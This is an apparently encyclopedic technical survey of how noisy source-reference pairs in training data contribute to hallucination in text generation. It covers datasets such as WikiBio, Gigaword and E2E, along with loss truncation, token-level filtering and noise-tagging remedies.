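# Training-data noise as a cause of hallucination and unfaithful text in language generation

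## What noisy training data and unfaithful text are

Language generation is the automatic writing of text, such as summarising an article, putting a table into sentences, translating a letter or answering a question. Nearly all current systems are neural networks that learned to write from large numbers of examples, most of them written by people. Their output reads well, but some of it contains statements that the input does not support or that are false. Researchers call this hallucination. One of the oldest explanations is that the training examples have the same fault. If the summaries in a training set contain information that the articles do not, a system that learns to imitate them may also add unsupported information. Such faulty examples are called noise, and researchers disagree about how much hallucination they cause.

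### How a text generator learns

A dataset for a generation task pairs sources with references. A source is the input that the text must be based on, such as an article, a table or a doctor's notes. A reference is a target text, usually written by a person. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced a typical dataset, RotoWire, in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*. It pairs tables of statistics from professional basketball games, with 628 entries on average, with journalists' reports of those games, about 337 words long.

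The network writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the text so far. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the reference. It does this by lowering the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the reference. This procedure does not compare the reference with the source. If a reporter mentions a player's knee injury and the table has no column for injuries, training still makes the network more likely to write about the knee.

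The early systems learned only from such pairs. Large language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want it to do. Noise can enter at both stages. A fine-tuning pair can have a reference that does not fit its source. Pretraining text, such as a web page, has no separate source, so noise there means false statements or corrupt text.

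### Hallucination, faithfulness and omission

*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines an output as unfaithful if it has any span that the source does not support. In an invented example of what can go wrong, a program must write one sentence that uses every field of this source table: name, Lena Voss; occupation, cellist; born, Graz, 1950; award, Aldren Prize. It writes, "Lena Voss, a cellist born in Graz in 1960, studied in Vienna."

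The name, occupation and birthplace are faithful. The year is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the table. The studies in Vienna are an extrinsic hallucination because the table contains nothing about them. The sentence also omits the prize, which the instruction required. This omission is a coverage error, not a hallucination, and it does not make the sentence unfaithful under the definition above because it adds no unsupported span.

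Being faithful to a source is different from being factual, meaning true of the world. If Voss did study in Vienna, the phrase is factual but still unfaithful to the table. If the table has a typing error and Voss was born in 1951, a sentence with "1950" is faithful but false. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They add that true extrinsic material can make a text more informative, but most researchers treat it with caution because a reader cannot check it against the source. When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source, so hallucination can only mean false content.

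Papers do not all use "hallucination" in the same way. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count the loss of crucial details in a paraphrase as hallucination. They also classify the answer "Charles Dickens" to the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* as an intrinsic hallucination, which judges the output against the known answer rather than a source. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

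### Kinds of noise and where they come from

The crudest kind of noise is a mismatched pair, in which the reference belongs to a different source. For example, software that collects translations from the web may pair a sentence with the wrong translation. More often, the reference belongs to its source but matches it poorly.

Automatic pairing produces a great deal of this noise. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) describes how a program built WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 biographical tables, by pairing each table with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia article. The writer of that sentence was introducing an article, so it often contains information that the table lacks. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) give the example of Michael Dahlquist, whose reference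 correctly describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, although the table does not mention the band. This problem is usually called source–reference divergence, meaning that the reference contains things the source does not support, even if they are true. Three crowd workers judged each WikiBio pair that Dhingra and colleagues examined, and by majority vote 62% of the references contained information that the table did not support. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the workers agreed only fairly well (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement) on what a reader may reasonably infer from a table.

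Professional writers, by contrast, add material because they know more than the source contains. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40% of the content of RotoWire's basketball reports has no counterpart in the tables. In 30 reports that Wang read closely, 44% of the ungrounded statements concerned earlier games or career records and 21% concerned the team's schedule. The reporters' job was to interest basketball fans, and restating a table was only part of it.

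Crowd workers who write references for a dataset have the source in front of them, so they should stray from it less. But they still interpret the source before they write, as *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) points out, and interpreting it can add information it doesn't contain. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, in which the reference adds that the restaurant "is reasonably priced", a fact missing from the source.

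References can also leave things out. According to *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020), incomplete references can lead a model to cover only part of its source. Whether an omission is noise depends on the task, since a one-sentence biography should leave out most of the table but some descriptions must include every field. Finally, a reference can contradict its source, sometimes for innocent reasons. Wang found percentages that reporters had rounded differently from the tables.

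Some tasks involve divergence by design. Ji and colleagues point to open-ended conversation, where a good reply often adds an opinion or fact that was not in the input.

In general text, the noise consists of false statements. For example, Alansari and Luqman note that many popular accounts credit Thomas Edison alone with inventing the light bulb, and a model trained on them is prone to repeat the error. The literature calls such output an imitative falsehood. Alansari and Luqman list two related problems separately: texts that contradict one another, and facts that have changed since the text was written.

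### How the claim arose

In 2017, Wiseman and colleagues trained several networks on RotoWire, their collection of basketball data, and found that the reports were fluent but full of mistakes. About 72% of the statistics in the best network's reports matched the table, against 99% for a simple program that filled numbers into fixed sentences. In one report, the visiting team wins "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues describe this as the model hallucinating, and suggest that the phrase was probable as language but had no basis in the table. They also tried a second collection, of reports by fans, which were often tangential to the statistics. The best network scored 1.78 on this collection, compared with 14.49 on RotoWire, in BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference that runs to 100. They attributed the low score, "presumably", to noise, and dropped the collection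 without testing the guess. Noise is a poor explanation for some of the mistakes. For example, the report with the home crowd also says that the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets, an error the network is unlikely to have learned from a journalist's report.

Two years later the idea had become more definite. Dhingra and colleagues were mainly concerned with scoring, because a measure that compares an output only with a divergent reference penalises the output for being faithful. But they also remarked that one can view divergence as hallucination in the reference. Nie, Yao and colleagues wrote in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation* that systems hallucinate "especially when trained on loosely corresponding pairs". Filippova (2020) made the strongest claim in *Controlled Hallucinations*, describing unfaithful output as "primarily caused by imperfect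 quality of the training data".

Recent work is more cautious. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that a model trained on summaries that go beyond their articles learns to invent some content when summarising. But Alansari and Luqman treat data as one of six stages of development at which hallucination can originate, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, conclude that it rarely has a single cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says only that noisy, outdated or contradictory data "may contribute".

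These positions conflict less than they seem to. Filippova worked with a small network that had no pretraining and learned only from WikiBio, where most references add information that isn't in the source. A large language model can go wrong in many more ways. Its memory of pretraining text can override the source, and random sampling among likely tokens can pick a wrong one. Exposure bias can also let one early error lead to more, because the model always continues human text in training but continues its own text in use. Ji and colleagues list all of these causes and cite an experiment in which hallucination persisted even though the data contained very little divergence.

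### Three claims and the evidence for them

"Noise causes hallucination" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that noise can cause hallucination, in some system and to some degree. A stronger claim is that noise explains most of the hallucination in the systems people use. A still stronger claim is that cleaning the data is enough to eliminate hallucination. Researchers often argue for the weakest claim but write as if they had shown one of the others.

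The evidence also comes in three kinds. One is the audit, in which people read a sample of training pairs and count the references that stray from their sources. Audits produced the 62% figure for WikiBio and the 76.9% that Li and colleagues quote for the BBC summaries in the XSum dataset. They measure how common noise is, but they can't show that it affects what a network writes, because they don't compare a network trained on the noise with the same network trained without it. A network could in principle ignore much of the noise. Silkworm, for example, appears in very few biographies, so the network is unlikely to produce the name for another drummer. When Dhingra and colleagues had crowd workers choose between texts for naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, the workers preferred the best network's sentences to the references, which would be odd if the network had reproduced every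 defect in its training data. Finding more hallucination with the noisier of two datasets is weak evidence that noise is the cause, because the datasets will usually differ in other ways, such as how much rewording they require.

Researchers can make the missing comparison by injecting noise of a known kind and amount into the training data, retraining the network and checking whether its output changes. If everything else stays the same, a rise in hallucination beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from the added noise. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used this method to test whether particular patterns of bad pairs produce particular patterns of error. Injection is the best test of the weakest claim. It provides little evidence about the other two, because artificial noise may be easier or harder to learn than natural noise,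 and because the experiment does not measure the effect of noise already in the data.

One can estimate how much hallucination natural noise causes by removing the noise, retraining, and measuring how much the hallucination drops. If the cleaning was thorough, any hallucination that remains is evidence against the claim that cleaning is enough. Wang did this with RotoWire, trimming the reports to content that the tables support and retraining three existing networks with their settings unchanged. The share of extracted statistics that matched the table rose by 2.7 percentage points on average. For the simplest network, it rose from 74.8% to 79.9% on the test games, so about a fifth of its statistics were still wrong.

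This effect may be larger than it looks, because the measure misses much of what Wang removed. It checks only statements that correspond to an entry in the table, so an invented injury or fixture doesn't lower the score. The fill-in program of Wiseman and colleagues ended its reports with a stock sentence saying that one team would go home to play the Dallas Mavericks, whatever the real schedule, and it still scored 99%. The experiment therefore shows that ungrounded references also damage a network's handling of facts that are in the table, but it doesn't show how far extrinsic hallucination fell.

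Removal has another difficulty, which is that it changes more than the noise. Fillippova scored every WikiBio pair by the share of distinct words in the reference that do not occur in the table,

$$hal(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|},$$

where $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the source and the reference. She then trained a network on the cleanest fifth of the data. An automatic score for precision, roughly how much of the output has support, barely moved (75.9 to 76.3), while the matching score for recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Perhaps cleaning does little, or perhaps the network suffered from losing four fifths of its examples. A control that discarded the same number of pairs at random would have helped to separate the two.

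Filippova's own remedy avoids the problem by keeping all the data. She tagged each source with the noise level of its pair, trained the network on every pair, and always supplied the lowest-noise tag when generating text. In a sample of 200 tables, human raters judged 76% of the tagged network's sentences fully faithful, against 51% of the ordinary network's. Some of that gain may come from brevity, since low-noise references tend to be short and the tagged network covered slightly fewer table cells (4.3 against 4.5). With a different noise score, which flags a word when a network without access to the table predicts it better than one with access, coverage stayed at 4.5 and the faithful share was 66%. The training examples and architecture were the same in every case, so the improvement must come from the network's ability to tell noisy pairs from clean ones. For WikiBio, this is good evidence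 that noise causes a substantial part of the hallucination. It is weaker evidence on whether perfect cleaning would remove the rest, because even the lowest-noise tag covers a fifth of a very noisy dataset.

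## Gigaword headlines: why likelihood training copies bad references

Filippova's experiment on WikiBio showed that a network can separate noisy references from clean ones when they are labelled, but it imitated both when they were not. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) attribute this kind of imitation to log loss. They argue that the network's design hardly matters, because minimising log loss forces any network to give probability to every kind of reference in the training data, including the bad ones.

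Kang and Hashimoto's main dataset is Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with the article's headline. The editor who wrote the headline knew the whole story, but the network is given only the first sentence. In one pair, the sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system in five years. The headline is "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday", but the sentence does not mention Thursday. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines and found that 35% required facts missing from the sentence. Some of these are hardly mistakes, such as "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows", a pun that counts as noise because the sentence mentions only that Donna Shalala is sporting a moustache to promote public health.

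Headlines with new facts were much harder for an ordinary trained network to predict. Their mean log loss was 34.3, against 20.5 for the others, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required new facts. Part of the gap may reflect length, since a headline's loss is the sum of its words' losses.

### What log loss rewards

Write $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the distribution of references $y$ given a source $x$, and $\hat p(y\mid x)$ for the network's distribution. Log loss is one of the two terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

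$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p) = -E_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log \hat p] + E_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log p_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is the log loss, averaged over the references. The second term depends only on the data, so minimising log loss is the same as minimising KL divergence. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With enough data, a flexible enough network that minimises log loss therefore produces each kind of reference, including the noisy ones, exactly as often as it appears in the dataset.

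Likelihood training heavily penalizes a network for giving any reference a very low probability. In natural logarithms, a reference with probability one half adds 0.7 to the loss, one with probability 1 in 100 adds 4.6, and one with probability 1 in a million adds 13.8. A single reference with probability zero makes the total loss infinite, however well the network predicts the rest.

### A worked example with weekdays

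Suppose that 35% of the headlines in an invented dataset end with "on" and a weekday, that the articles never name the day, and that the five working days are equally common. Let $q$ be the probability that the network adds a weekday. Its expected loss on this choice is

$$L(q) = -0.35\log q - 0.65\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.35$, where it equals 0.65. At $q = 0.01$ the loss is 1.62, and at $q = 0$ it is infinite. So the network that never adds a weekday, which is the faithful one, gets the worst possible score. Once the network has written "on", the best it can do is to give each day a probability of 20%.

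A perfectly fitted network that samples from its own distribution will therefore add a weekday to 35% of its headlines. It can only guess the day, so it is wrong four times out of five, or in 28% of all headlines. In the other 7%, the day is right by chance, but the headline is still unfaithful. Every weekday in the references was correct because the editors knew when the events happened. Training on true but unsupported statements has produced false ones, so source–reference divergence matters even in a dataset with no factual errors.

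A real case of this occurs in plain-language summaries of Cochrane medical reviews, which Flores and Cohan (2024) studied in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*. These reference summaries often include the stock phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the abstract lacks. Networks fine-tuned on them reproduce the phrase, which they very likely learned from the references, and make up the date. For one review of a treatment in pregnancy, one network dated the evidence to February 2019, another to September 2016, and a third to both May 2017 and March 2017.

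Most real noise is less regular than in this example. An article may contain clues to the missing fact, and no network fits its data perfectly. The example also leaves out exposure bias, which the section on machine translation covers.

### How decoding changes the rate

The 35% holds only if the system samples each word in proportion to its probability. Many systems choose words differently. The method of choosing is called decoding, and changing it can change how much a system hallucinates, even if the network stays the same.

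If the system always picks the most likely next word, it always ends the headline (65%) instead of adding "on" (35%), and the hallucination rate drops to zero. Suppose instead that 65% of the training headlines had a weekday. The same rule would then add a weekday to every headline, while sampling would add one to 65%. Because the rule also picks the same day each time, the day would be wrong in about 80% of the headlines.

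Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If the total is 60%, an option with at least 60% of the probability is the only one in the set. The hallucination rate is then 0% if 35% of the references have a weekday and 100% if 65% do. If the share is between 40% and 60%, both options stay in the set and the rate is the same as in ordinary sampling. A search for the most likely complete headline chooses the version without a weekday even when 65% of the references have one, because that version has a probability of 35% and each of the five versions with a weekday has only 13%.

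Decoding can therefore suppress a minority pattern and amplify a majority one. Researchers have measured amplification in trained dialogue systems, as the section on Wizard of Wikipedia describes. Most Gigaword headlines are faithful, so choosing likely outputs should help suppress the unfaithful ones.

### A measure with an upper limit

Kang and Hashimoto's alternative to KL divergence is total variation distance (TV), which measures how easily one can tell the network's texts from the references. Mix the two in equal numbers and let the best possible classifier guess where each text came from. If $L^*$ is twice the classifier's error rate, then

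$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV} = 1 - L^*$$

TV is 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin toss and 1 when it is always right. In the weekday example, a network that never adds a weekday and otherwise writes exactly like the editors has a TV of 0.35 but an infinite KL divergence.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p)$$

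A network with a very small KL divergence must therefore produce text that is hard to distinguish from the references. When the KL divergence is large, the inequality gives no useful bound, since TV can't exceed 1.

Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve (a Gaussian) to data drawn from two. Most of the data lie around zero and represent valid references, while a smaller group to the right represents noise. Minimising log loss stretches the curve over both groups and puts its peak at about 3, where there is almost no data. Minimising TV keeps the curve on the main group. Choosing more likely outputs doesn't fix the log-loss fit, because its most likely output is a bad one.

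This picture depends on a model too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A network that can represent headlines both with and without weekdays brings both TV and KL divergence to zero by adding a weekday 35% of the time. The faithful network, which never adds one, has a TV of 0.35 and an infinite KL divergence. TV therefore penalises faithfulness less than KL divergence does, but it still doesn't favour it.

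### Loss truncation

TV is hard to minimise directly, so Kang and Hashimoto keep log loss and remove part of the data. Suppose one removes a fraction $c$ of the reference distribution and calls what remains $p_t$, so that $p_{\text{ref}} = (1-c)\,p_t + c\,q$ for some distribution $q$. Their Proposition 1 is that, for any $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

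Removing a fraction $c$ moves the distribution by at most $c$ in total variation (TV), and Pinsker's inequality limits the distance from $p_t$ to the network. To complete the proof, we add the two distances, square the sum and use the fact that TV never exceeds 1.

For the network that never adds a weekday, $c$ is 0.35 and the KL term is zero, so the right-hand side is finite, at 0.82. But Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6 in their Gigaword experiments, which makes $2c + c^2$ equal to 1.56. Squared TV is never more than 1, so the proposition guarantees nothing there. The argument gives a tighter bound before squaring: TV is at most $c$ plus the square root of half the KL term. This bound can still be informative at 0.6. Either way, support for the method has to come from experiments.

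There are far too many subsets of the data to search for the one whose removal gives the lowest bound. Kang and Hashimoto instead drop the examples with the highest loss, which their audit had found to be mostly noisy.

1. Train the network on all the data with ordinary log loss. On Gigaword this "hotstart" took 100,000 of the 200,000 updates. Losses early in training reveal little about quality, and even a noisy headline can teach the network how headlines sound.
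2. Keep a record of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and use it to estimate the loss that separates the highest fraction $c$ from the rest.
3. In each new batch, set the loss of every example above that cutoff to zero, so that only the others change the network. Update the cutoff as training goes on.
4. Optionally, apply rejection sampling when generating. Sample a number of headlines for the article, rank them by the probability the network gives them, and pick one at random from the top tenth.

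Crowd workers rated headlines for factual accuracy, meaning how much of a headline's information appeared in the article. The test covered 312 articles, with two workers for each. The network with truncation and rejection sampling scored 3.79, and the human headlines scored 3.63. An ordinary network scored 3.51 with beam search, a decoding method that searches for a highly probable complete output. The standard errors were 0.05 or 0.06, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The human headlines are a weak standard for factual accuracy, however, because about a third of them contain facts the article sentence lacks.

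The comparison doesn't show how much truncation contributed, because Kang and Hashimoto never rated the factual accuracy of the truncated network without rejection sampling, or of the ordinary network with it. Rejection sampling favours probable outputs, and the other scores suggest that doing so matters a great deal. The ordinary network scored 2.96 with plain sampling, and beam search, which also favours probable outputs, raised its score by 0.55. That is about twice the further gain from switching from beam search to the combined method. It also suggests that the trained network resembled the weekday example more than the single bell curve, since its more probable outputs were better.

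Kang and Hashimoto evaluated truncation alone on HUSE, which combines human ratings of how typical a text is with the network's probabilities to estimate how easily outputs can be told apart from references. A score of 1 means that nobody could tell them apart. Truncation raised the score from 0.55 to 0.58, with the quality part rising from 0.58 to 0.70 and the diversity part falling from 0.98 to 0.88. These results don't show whether the headlines became more faithful, because the raters judged how typical they were.

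The method also discards faithful headlines. If 35% of the headlines are noisy and the method drops 60%, then at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines were faithful, and the network loses more than a third of its faithful examples for the second half of training. The lost examples are the hard ones, such as headlines with rare names or unusual wording. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that the method pushes the network towards titles that are easy to predict.

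### Truncation without rejection sampling

Flores and Cohan later ran much of the missing test. They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained network, on five datasets with and without loss truncation. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a date, number, proper noun or, in the two medical datasets, a medical condition that was not in the source. The table gives mean losses after one pass through the training data.

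| Dataset | Noisy references, out of 100 | Loss of noisy and clean references | Hallucinating outputs, ordinary training | Hallucinating outputs, loss truncation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 68 | 0.651 and 0.437 | 69.3% | 42.7% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 80 | 0.080 and 0.032 | 35.7% | 4.6% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 14 | 0.055 and 0.034 | 17.0% | 14.2% |
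| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 74 | 0.134 and 0.112 | 68.1% | 58.8% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 83 | 0.049 and 0.043 | 76.9% | 72.6% |

Truncation reduced hallucination on all five datasets, so it works without rejection sampling, though these are single runs. It worked best on the medical data and did little for XSum. Flores and Cohan attribute the weak result to overlap between the losses of noisy and clean references, which means no cutoff separates them well. Their figures support this, since the two datasets with the smallest relative gap in loss, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, also had the smallest relative falls in hallucination. The XSum result has another possible cause. The version of BART they started from had already learned from XSum's noisy summaries, so truncation came too late to keep that noise out.

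In four of the five datasets in the table, the hallucination rate after ordinary training is within seven points of the rate in the references, as expected if the network copies its data. The exception is MedEasi, where 80% of references are noisy but 36% of outputs contain hallucinations. The match may look closer than it is, because the crude check for missing names and numbers probably flags some supported ones in both references and outputs.

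Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, got an even weaker result on XSum from dropping whole summaries with a high loss, which did not improve factual accuracy over ordinary training, according to an automatic checker. Dropping individual high-loss tokens did improve it. Their explanation is that three or four unsupported words in a summary of twenty barely change its average loss. In a summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, whose first name the article omits, their method dropped "Jack" and "until 2018" from training and kept most of the rest. However, it made mistakes in the middle of words, such as dropping "flank" as unsupported but keeping the ending "er", which is easy to predict after "flank".

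Goyal and colleagues also found that BART learned the supported words of XSum summaries earlier in training than the hallucinated ones. This somewhat supports using a hotstart, since a network has time to learn the task before it learns much of the noise.

### When low probability is not an error

A token can have a high loss even when the reference is correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, give the example of a network that assigns a low probability to "house" because it has spread the rest over "building", "hotel" and "mansion", which would also fit. Loss is also high early in training, when the network gives every word a tiny probability. Loss truncation treats these cases like real errors because it uses only the probability of the reference token.

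Error Norm Truncation looks at the whole distribution. It represents the reference token $y_t$ as a vector $\mathrm{OH}(y_t)$ with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and measures the distance to the network's prediction:

$$q(y_t, x) = \left\| \hat p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) - \mathrm{OH}(y_t) \right\|_2$$

Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.1. If nine other tokens have 0.1 each, the distance is 0.95. If a single other token has the remaining 0.9, the distance is 1.27. The log loss is 2.3 in both cases. At the start of training, when the probability is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, the distance is close to 1. The method skips tokens whose distance is above a cutoff, so it mainly removes those where the network confidently predicted something else.

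Li, Xu and colleagues reused Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and marked the unsupported tokens. With a pretrained BART, the distances of supported and unsupported tokens overlapped less than their losses did. They also added noise to a million English–French pairs by inserting English sentences paired with themselves as "translations". When the added noise was half the size of the clean data, the BLEU score of ordinary training fell from 36.5 to 28.6, while loss truncation reached 29.4 and Error Norm Truncation 32.4. At 10% noise, ordinary training scored 34.9, higher than loss truncation (33.2) and Error Norm Truncation (33.3). On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the gains were around half a point of word overlap or less.

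None of these experiments measured hallucination in the output, and the method may not remove noise such as the added weekdays. Once a network has learned that a weekday often follows "on", each of the five days has a probability of 0.2 and a distance of only 0.89, less than in the harmless case of ten equally good words. The word "on" has a distance of 0.92. The method can recognise errors that are unlikely under the network's predictions, but once the network has learned a common pattern of unsupported additions, those additions look like ordinary variety in wording.

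### Fine-tuning large models

Recent work applies the same idea to large language models, which have already learned much about a task before fine-tuning starts. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced $-\log p$ with $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the reference token. Under log loss, the gradient on the reference token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest for the least likely tokens. Under $-p$, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and almost vanishes for those tokens.

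With this objective, the best network in the weekday example never adds a weekday, because the expected value of $-p$ for the choice is $-0.65 + 0.30q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$. If 65% of the references had a weekday, the best network would always add one. Training with this objective therefore has the same effect as picking the most likely word at decoding, including the same danger when most references are noisy.

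In mathematics, where pretrained models are strong, replacing log loss with $-p$ raised scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7 on five tests after fine-tuning with log loss, 36.5 with $-p$, and 38.2 with log loss restricted to tokens whose probability was at least 0.2. In medical reasoning the two objectives performed about equally. On letter-art puzzles, which had hardly appeared in the models' earlier training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% with log loss and none with $-p$. An improbable token is more likely to be noise when pretraining has covered the subject well, because in an unfamiliar subject the improbable tokens are what the model has to learn.

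*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of tokens where the model is confident, which suppresses learning where it confidently expects something other than the reference. In models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning. For Qwen3-4B, the average score on general tests fell by 1.0 point instead of 4.6, with almost no difference in mathematics. But the mathematics examples were all correctly answered problems, so the conflicting tokens were places where the model would have written something else, not factual errors. A method that uses the model's confidence to find noise can't distinguish between the two.

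Researchers disagree about what to do with such tokens. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) recommends keeping a strong emphasis on positions where the model is confident and wrong, because mistakes there are the serious ones, and giving less weight to positions where many words would do. Diao and colleagues do nearly the opposite. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) instead filters tokens by how updates to a model affect them. All four papers evaluate task performance or forgetting, and none of these methods has yet been shown to make large models more faithful to a source.

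### Labelling noise instead of discarding it

WikiBio references normally add information that isn't in the source, so dropping surprising examples makes little sense there. Training with Filippova's noise tags, a kind of control token, still uses log loss, and the network still copies the references, but separately for each tag. If 5% of the headlines with the cleanest tag added a weekday, a perfectly fitted network given that tag would add one 5% of the time, whatever the rate in the rest of the data. The tags' effectiveness therefore depends on how well the score sorts the pairs by noise.

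Her word-overlap score treats every paraphrase and inference as noise. It gives a high score to a sentence calling Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager, because the table does not list an occupation or mention Yugoslavia. Her other score compares the network that sees the table ($LM_x$) with one trained only on the references ($LM$):

$$hal_{LM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left[\, \tilde y_t \neq y_t \ \text{and}\ p_{LM}(y_t) > p_{LM_x}(y_t) \,\right]$$

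Here $\tilde y_t$ is the token that the network with the table predicts, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold. If the table gives the profession "writer" but no nationality, the network with the table predicts "writer" after "is a", while the network without it gives some probability to "French". When the reference continues with "French", the network without the table gives that word a higher probability, which suggests that the word didn't come from the table. Nedoklan's sentence scores zero because the names of his clubs and his years as a manager make both jobs predictable.

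Human raters judged 80% of the sentences from this version faithful or mostly faithful, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. They judged 96% fluent, compared with 90%. A system that Tian and colleagues built to avoid hallucination reached 92% on the same measure of faithfulness, but it covered 4.1 table cells per sentence, compared with 4.5, and needed substantial changes to the network.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, use a similar pair of tags with Llama 2 for long answers based on retrieved documents. They don't have to score noise because they create it themselves. Switching off 100 retrieval heads, the parts of the network that copy information from the documents, makes the model produce unfaithful answers with errors much like its natural ones. They then fine-tune the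 model on faithful answers with a positive tag and on the manufactured ones with a negative tag. During generation, the system computes predictions under both tags and shifts the positive ones further from the negative ones.

According to an automatic checker, the documents supported 82.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's statements, compared with 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 83.8% and 74.4%. These results combine the effects of the tags and the extra decoding step. On one set of questions, however, the smaller model's answers covered 42% of the points in the human answers, down from 48%.

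## Restaurant descriptions: cleaning the E2E dataset

Going by the weekday example, a network trained with log loss should copy whatever kind of noise its references contain. In WikiBio and Gigaword, that noise is mostly added facts. In E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, it is mostly omissions, so a network trained on E2E should mainly leave things out. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, found that it does. Cleaning the data removed up to 97% of the errors, but very little of that improvement came from a fall in hallucination.

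### The task and the slot error rate

Each source in E2E lists up to eight attributes of a restaurant, called slots, with their values. The slots are the name, type of venue, food, price range, customer rating, area, family-friendliness and a nearby landmark. The system has to mention every slot in the list and add nothing. Crowd workers wrote the references, about eight for each list.

One list in the dataset has seven slots describing Cotto, a coffee shop serving English food at the riverside, near the Portland Arms, with prices under £20 and a low customer rating. One of its references states all seven correctly. Another puts Cotto in the city centre and omits the price. A third calls it a cheap coffee shop with one star but omits the food and the area.

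The slot error rate (SER) counts such mistakes:

$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong value}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

The city-centre description has one missing slot and one wrong value, so its SER is 2/7, or 28.6%. The one-star description has two missing slots and gets the same score. The rate therefore counts both hallucinations and omissions. The wrong area is an intrinsic hallucination, and the other three mistakes are omissions.

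It also misses anything outside the eight slots. Nie and colleagues quote a reference which says that the Golden Palace specialises in breakfast. The input doesn't mention breakfast, but a program that looks for slot values can't detect the addition because no slot covers meals. Some later work uses a measure that misses even more. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, report excellent slot accuracy for GPT-2 models fine-tuned on E2E and three other datasets, but slot accuracy only checks how many of the input's values appear in the output, so a description can include invented content and still get a perfect score.

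Estimates of how many E2E pairs contain an error range from 28% to about 40%. The lower figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who had crowd workers check a sample of 100 test pairs. The workers found that the text left out a slot in 24% of the pairs, contradicted one in 4%, and never added one.

### Changing the inputs to fit the texts

Dušek and colleagues corrected the inputs rather than the texts, because a program can do that. Their script searches each text for phrases that express a slot value and builds a new input from what it finds. For the city-centre description of Cotto, it deletes the price and changes "riverside" to "city centre". The new input is wrong about Cotto, but this doesn't matter for training, since the aim is text that is faithful to its input.

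The script measured an SER of 16.37% in the original dataset. Dušek and colleagues checked 200 of the corrected training examples by hand and found that the script's own SER was 4.2%, with at least one mistake in 39 of the examples. Some of these mistakes create a new kind of noise. For example, the script didn't recognise "a price range of £20" in a fourth description of Cotto as a price, so it deleted the price from the input. A slightly wrong value has become source–reference divergence, because the text now states a price that its input doesn't contain.

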